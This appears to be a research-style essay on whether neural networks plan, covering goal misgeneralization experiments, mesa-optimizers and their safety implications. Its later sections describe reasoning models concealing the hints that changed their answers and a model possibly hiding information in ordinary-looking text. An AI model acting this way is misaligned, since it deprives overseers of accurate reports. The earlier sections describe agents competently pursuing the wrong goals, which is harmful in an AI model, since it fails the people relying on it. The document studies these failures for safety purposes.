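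To show that a network compares lines of play, researchers have to find at least two lines in the network, then change the prospects of one and see whether the choice moves towards the other. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tried this with 609 puzzles in which Leela's network gave two first moves a probability of about one half each. Interfering with the square where one line's third move would land often made the network favour the first move of the other line. A network that weighed the two lines by their later moves would respond this way.

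Cruz also found weak effects from moves as far ahead as the seventh. The same head could serve the third, fifth and seventh moves, which suggests that the network reuses a mechanism at different depths. But the head mattered mainly when the squares involved formed certain patterns, and other heads took over in positions without a checkmate. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The evidence is stronger in Sokoban, because researchers can see the two routes, the connections through which they compete, and what happens without those connections.

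A network can also find a good move and then not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right move, usually a sacrifice, but the last layers replaced it with a safer one. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found were present in these puzzles too. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

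Imitating the planner more closely would have avoided most of these mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues ran the tree search from Leela's training on the same puzzles, and it preferred the correct move in 99.4% of them. The policy had therefore learned to look ahead, but it had also learned to prefer safe moves, and this preference sometimes overrode the lookahead. This is another reason for a judge to check whether a plan inside a network determines what the system does.

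### Planned words in language models

Researchers have begun to look for the same signs in language models. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Before the model wrote the second line, its internal activity represented words that could end the line, such as "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they inserted an unrelated word, it wrote a line that led up to that word.

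The planned word thus affects the words before it, which a probe alone could not have shown. The result is better evidence that the model prepares a future word than that it searches among plans. Two candidate rhymes are present at once, but they could come from a simple association with the end of the first line, and their presence does not show that the model predicted how each line would turn out and chose the better one. Taufeeque and colleagues add that explanations of this kind hold only for the prompt under study, whereas an analysis of the weights applies to every input.

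### Planning in training and planning at runtime

The tests let us sort the systems by whether planning produced the stored policy and, separately, by whether the finished system plans when it acts. A question mark means the runtime entry is in doubt.

| | Plans at runtime | Does not plan at runtime |
|---|---|---|
| **Planning in training or beforehand** | AlphaZero and MuZero with tree search; Leela's network alone (?) | Table agent; explicit MPC; Dyna's value table once learning stops; Dreamer 4's policy (?); the 2024 chess transformer trained on Stockfish (?) |
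| **No planning in training or beforehand** | Calculating agent; ordinary MPC; Sokoban agent | The table agent's twin |

Planning during training does not imply planning when acting, or the reverse. Explicit MPC comes from a full optimization but performs none when it acts. The Sokoban agent plans when it acts, although its training procedure included no planner. The agent did plan during the later part of its training, since it was practising with the same network, but it must have developed the ability first, and rewards for ordinary play were enough to produce it.

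Leela's network has a question mark because the evidence that it looks ahead is strong, but the evidence that it compares lines is still limited. Dreamer 4's policy and the chess transformer have question marks because nobody has ruled out a learned search inside them. Jenner and colleagues point out that the transformer resembles Leela's network in design and strength, so it may also have learned to look ahead.

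AlphaZero and MuZero are in the same cell of the table as Leela's network, but programmers wrote their tree search. Of the systems in the table, only the Sokoban agent and, less certainly, Leela's network have learned to plan at runtime.

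## What the verdict changes for safety

Suppose an evaluator tests a policy that learned from a planner and finds no sign that it searches when it acts. The developers want to know which precautions they can drop. The verdict matters for precautions that exist because a planner can work out a course of action nobody has seen before, but other precautions apply to any competent policy, whether or not it searches.

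### How far behaviour can stray from training

Millidge thought his distinction between direct and amortized optimization mattered for safety. A direct optimizer, such as a tree search, is limited mainly by computing time. With enough of it, the search can find a course of action quite unlike any it found before, and the designers can control little except the objective. An amortized policy extends patterns from its training examples, so Millidge expected it to behave in new conditions much as it had before. The designers can also influence it by choosing the examples. He thought sudden jumps in ability were less likely too, since a network needs a great many examples to learn what a planner can work out from the rules.

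Millidge made a similar argument about scale. Training data defines a probability distribution over answers, and more computing power brings the network closer to that distribution. If the distribution gives dangerous answers almost no probability, a more powerful network should be safer, and the main remaining risk is that it generalizes wrongly. Millidge's example is a request for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to align AI. No such book is in the data, so even a perfect model of the data would write only what people today imagine the book might contain. By the same reasoning, it would not produce an attack far beyond anything in its data.

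One reader replied that almost anything can be described as modelling a distribution. If a data set recorded what a superintelligent planner would do in every situation, a network that perfectly imitated those choices would be as dangerous as the planner. The objection is especially relevant to policies that learn from a planner. AlphaZero's search keeps finding better moves than its network would choose, and the network learns from them, so it can stay close to its training examples and still choose moves unlike any that a person has checked.

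The reader who pointed out that extra computing power could make more examples added that a large enough set would include the unwanted solutions a direct optimizer might find, and that removing them could be as hard as removing bad options from a search. Another reader questioned Millidge's hope that developers could use scaling laws, which relate a network's error to its size and the amount of training data, to predict how a policy generalizes. Those laws describe errors on data like the training data. The reader expected errors on unfamiliar data to shrink too, but saw no way to say by how much, because nobody can list all the unfamiliar data a system might encounter.

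Millidge accepted that a policy that seems amortized might contain a search, and that people would then overestimate its safety. He thought a powerful search was unlikely in the networks of the time, because a single pass through them has a fixed number of steps and no loops. A reader replied that nobody knows what structure a direct optimizer needs. Later evidence gives the reader some support, since Leela's network looks ahead in a single pass without a memory or repeated layers. The Sokoban network also plans, but it has both of those features.

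Millidge's argument is about how predictable a policy's actions are. Even if the policy does no hidden search, familiar actions can have bad results when the environment changes. For example, the table agent keeps walking to the right after the rewards at the two ends switch places.

### Agents that went to the wrong place

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built agents that did something similar in video games. They use "goal misgeneralization" for cases in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but appears to pursue the wrong goal. If it stops doing anything sensible, they call that a failure of capability. Their agents were networks without memory that learned by trial and error, with no planner, usually on 100,000 generated levels. The researchers then changed one feature of the levels:

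| Game | During training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right-hand end | The coin is in a random place | Generally ignored the coin and ran to the end |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the upper right corner | The cheese is in a random place | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | The target is a yellow line | There is a yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
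| Keys and chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chest |

The last game is the one Barnett had imagined. The agent was rewarded for opening chests, so half of the keys in the test were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys it already held, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. The agent's behaviour in the maze with a line is less clearly a mistake, since nothing in training showed whether the target's colour or shape mattered.

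In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give examples from several other domains and stress that the problem can arise even when developers specify the goal correctly. In CoinRun, the agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, but it learned to run right because this always led to the coin in training.

More varied training helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents went for the coin much more often. The maze agent needed more variation, because it kept using location as a guide when the cheese could be anywhere in a small region near the corner, and stopped only when the region was quite large.

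*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) helps explain why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose the coin is worth 10 points and is away from the end in one training level in 1,000. A policy that always runs to the end averages 9.99 points, so training that stops slightly short of the best average may leave it unchanged. Regret is the best possible score on a level minus the policy's score, so this policy's regret on the exceptional level is 10, the maximum possible. The paper proves that approximately minimising the largest regret rules out goal misgeneralization, whereas approximately maximising the average can leave it in place. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than random variation of the levels, though they did not always find the policy that minimises the largest regret.

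Developers can vary the levels or train against regret without knowing whether the policy searches, so neither precaution depends on the verdict.

### A wrong goal or a misplaced habit

Langosco and colleagues also tested what the CoinRun agent was heading for by making the wall at the end of the level passable. An agent heading for the place where the coin used to be should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. This looks more like a habit of moving right than an attempt to reach a place. But the agent also avoided enemies and obstacles in levels it had never seen, so it was doing more than repeating a fixed series of moves.

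Langosco and colleagues define goal-directed behaviour by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent is trying to reach some square, or it follows a fixed rule about what to do when it faces a wall, an empty square and so on. They count the behaviour as goal-directed if the first explanation makes the path more probable. On a 20-by-20 grid, paths to the goal's old location were rated goal-directed with a probability of 0.9999. Paths that were random until they met a memorized route got 0.07. The researchers generated these paths themselves, so the calculation tests the definition and not the trained agents. A table with the right move for every square would also produce the paths to the goal's old location. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

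A later study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), looked more closely at a maze network of this kind and found that it went to the cheese in some mazes and to the cheese's old location in others. Three features of the maze predicted which it would do with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. One was the straight-line distance to the cheese, which mattered even after controlling for the number of steps needed to get there. An agent that compared routes should respond to the number of steps rather than the straight-line distance, since there may be walls in between. The network seems more likely to go to cheese that is visibly close, as one would expect from a habit.

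The largest of these studies is more favourable to talk of goals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Most of the agents then had a second stage of training with a different object. Brown and Young put every agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and counted which object it reached first in 100 attempts per pair. They asked whether a single score for each object could account for an agent's choices, using the rule

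P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 1 more than B and B scores 1 more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73%, and A over C 88%. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the data predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training did not require the agents to have such orderly preferences among objects that had never appeared together.

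Demski had allowed that a system that doesn't represent a goal might make only unrelated errors. Brown and Young's agents made related errors, but nobody tested whether they represent a goal or search for it. An agent could show the same preferences if each colour and shape attracted it with a certain strength, without any part of the network comparing the objects' scores.

The agents often kept preferences from the first stage of training through the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. Developers also train language models in stages, so an evaluator who looks only at the last stage may miss where a preference came from. Brown and Young could predict much of the result from the list of training goals alone, using one model with 57 parameters for all the agents, whose networks have 4.8 million parameters each. But a version of the model that ignored the order of the stages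 predicted nearly as well, and each agent came from a single training run. These agents usually gave more weight to shape than to colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' maze agent usually preferred the matching colour, so it would be unwise to assume that such details hold for other systems.

The experiments show that the agents competently pursued the wrong targets in a behavioural sense, but give no good evidence that they chose those targets by comparing outcomes. The CoinRun agent in particular seems to have learned little more than a skilled habit.

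### Whether only search makes such errors catastrophic

In one online discussion of these terms, a commenter said that generalization errors are not a huge problem unless the system contains a learned optimizer, but that a sufficiently powerful optimizer with slightly wrong goals could end the world. The other participant thought both cases were equally dangerous and doubted that they differ clearly, since any AI that does a task well is in some sense optimizing for it. The first commenter replied that recalling actions that worked before differs from predicting and ranking consequences.

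The example of the new wall in the corridor showed that the difference is real. New safeguards should be more reliable against a policy that doesn't search, as long as neither the training data nor the planner's simulations included similar safeguards.

However, a policy could cause a catastrophe without search. As Langosco and colleagues argue, an agent with the wrong goal is dangerous because of its capabilities, and training can make a policy very capable without teaching it to search. A policy that controls a power grid could cause a blackout without finding a new strategy if it had already learned to switch off lines.

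Planning can also make an error worse before the policy acts. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the outcomes of actions and one that predicts reward. If the reward model is biased, improving the outcome model can do harm, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

For an extreme example in the corridor, suppose a planner's reward model swaps the two payments, so it plans to reach cell 1, and its other model reverses the controls, so it predicts that "right" moves the agent left. Starting from cell 4, it chooses "right" in every cell, reaches cell 7 by accident and earns 7 points. If an engineer corrects the controls but not the payments, the planner goes to cell 1 and earns 1 point. If the planner fills a list instead of acting, the same correction changes all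 five entries from "right" to "left". The table agent then walks to the wrong end, even though it has no reward model and does no planning.

### What an inspector can find

If the danger is a mesa-optimizer with the wrong mesa-objective, an inspector could try to find that objective in the weights and check it. This would not work for risky systems that lack an explicit objective, as one reader pointed out in discussing Barnett's proposal. An inspector who finds no objective in the key-seeking network has learned something about its mechanism, but has no reason to expect the network to behave well when there are plenty of keys.

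The inspector may also find something that looks like an objective but isn't the one that matters. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents using a critic, a network that estimates future reward to guide the policy's training. The critic assigned much higher values to states at the end of a CoinRun level than to other states, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. Someone who took the critic for the agent's goal would have expected the agent to stay by the end wall, but the agent went through it, so the policy had learned something different from the critic that guided its training.

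An inspector has more to examine when a policy learned from a planner. The planner, its world model, its reward model and the examples it produced may all still exist, and their errors can pass into the policy. For example, the 2024 chess transformer's training data gave all forced checkmates the same value, so anyone who read the data could have foreseen that the network might choose slow checkmates.

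Checking the sources of training is not enough, though. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that developers may specify a goal imperfectly and the system may then also generalize badly. Leela's network shows how a policy can go wrong when its planner does not. In the puzzles where the network replaced a good move with a safer one, the tree search almost always chose correctly, so inspecting the search alone would have revealed almost nothing wrong. Comparing the planner's choices with the policy's would have exposed nearly all of these mistakes. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep the planner after training ends, although the comparison works only where the planner is reliable.

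A system that plans at runtime is easier to supervise in one respect, because it proposes targets that can be rejected before it pursues them. Zhao notes that rejecting bad targets can reduce goal misgeneralization as well as incompetence, although the part of the agent that judges the targets must also generalize well. A reactive policy proposes no target, so a supervisor sees only the next action. Removing the search from a system can therefore remove a useful place to intervene.

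### Search across many passes

Each pass through a language model's network produces one token, a word or part of a word, which becomes part of the input to the next pass. A sequence of passes may therefore contain a search even if no single pass does.

Suppose an agent in cell 4 of the corridor can write notes. Its first pass reads the payment on the right and writes "right: 7". The second reads the payment on the left and writes "left: 1". The third reads both notes and picks the direction with the larger number. The first two passes could be simple lookups, and the third only compares two numbers, but together they predict the results of two plans, score them and keep the better one. If the payment in cell 1 rises to 20, the second note becomes "left: 17" and the agent turns left. Someone who inspected each pass separately might not find a planner.

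Millidge had drawn this distinction himself. He thought a mesa-optimizer might form across linked passes even if it could not form within one, because earlier passes can leave information for later ones. He noted that scratchpads and external memory exist for this purpose. He also thought a model might be able to hide such information in ordinary-looking text.

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, have made the case much less hypothetical. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described training R1-Zero, a forerunner of its R1 model, with rewards mainly for correct final answers. During training, the model's working grew longer, and it began to check earlier steps and try other approaches. The model didn't learn to do this from a planner, though the text it first learned from contained plenty of human reasoning. DeepSeek had also tried using tree search in training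 but gave up on it. If such a model tries two approaches, checks both and keeps the better one, it searches at runtime, whatever happens inside a single pass.

However, the written comparison has to determine the answer, and sometimes it may not. Also in 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its working only 25% of the time, and R1 39% of the time. An evaluator can test whether the corridor agent's notes matter by changing "left: 1" to "left: 9". If the agent still goes right instead of turning left, its decision comes from somewhere else.

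Agents that use tools raise a further problem. One of Millidge's readers asked how to classify a system that solves a problem by writing a program, since the program may search even if the model that wrote it does not. Another reader expected people to build direct optimizers on top of amortized ones, as in AutoGPT, an early program that ran a language model in a loop to pursue a goal. Programmers wrote that loop, so the search need not make the network a mesa-optimizer. But it does make the system that acts, the network and loop together, a planner.

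This matters for Millidge's safety argument, which relies on dangerous answers being improbable. Suppose a language model proposes a particular harmful plan once in 1,000 attempts. If a loop collects 1,000 independent proposals, the chance that the harmful plan is among them is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the scoring rule favours that plan, the system will carry it out whenever it appears. The search therefore makes the harmful plan much more likely, even though the network stays as close to its training data as before.

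An evaluator therefore has to test the system with the memory, tools and number of steps it will have in use. If the developers later give it a notebook or let it run longer, the earlier verdict may no longer hold, even though the weights haven't changed.
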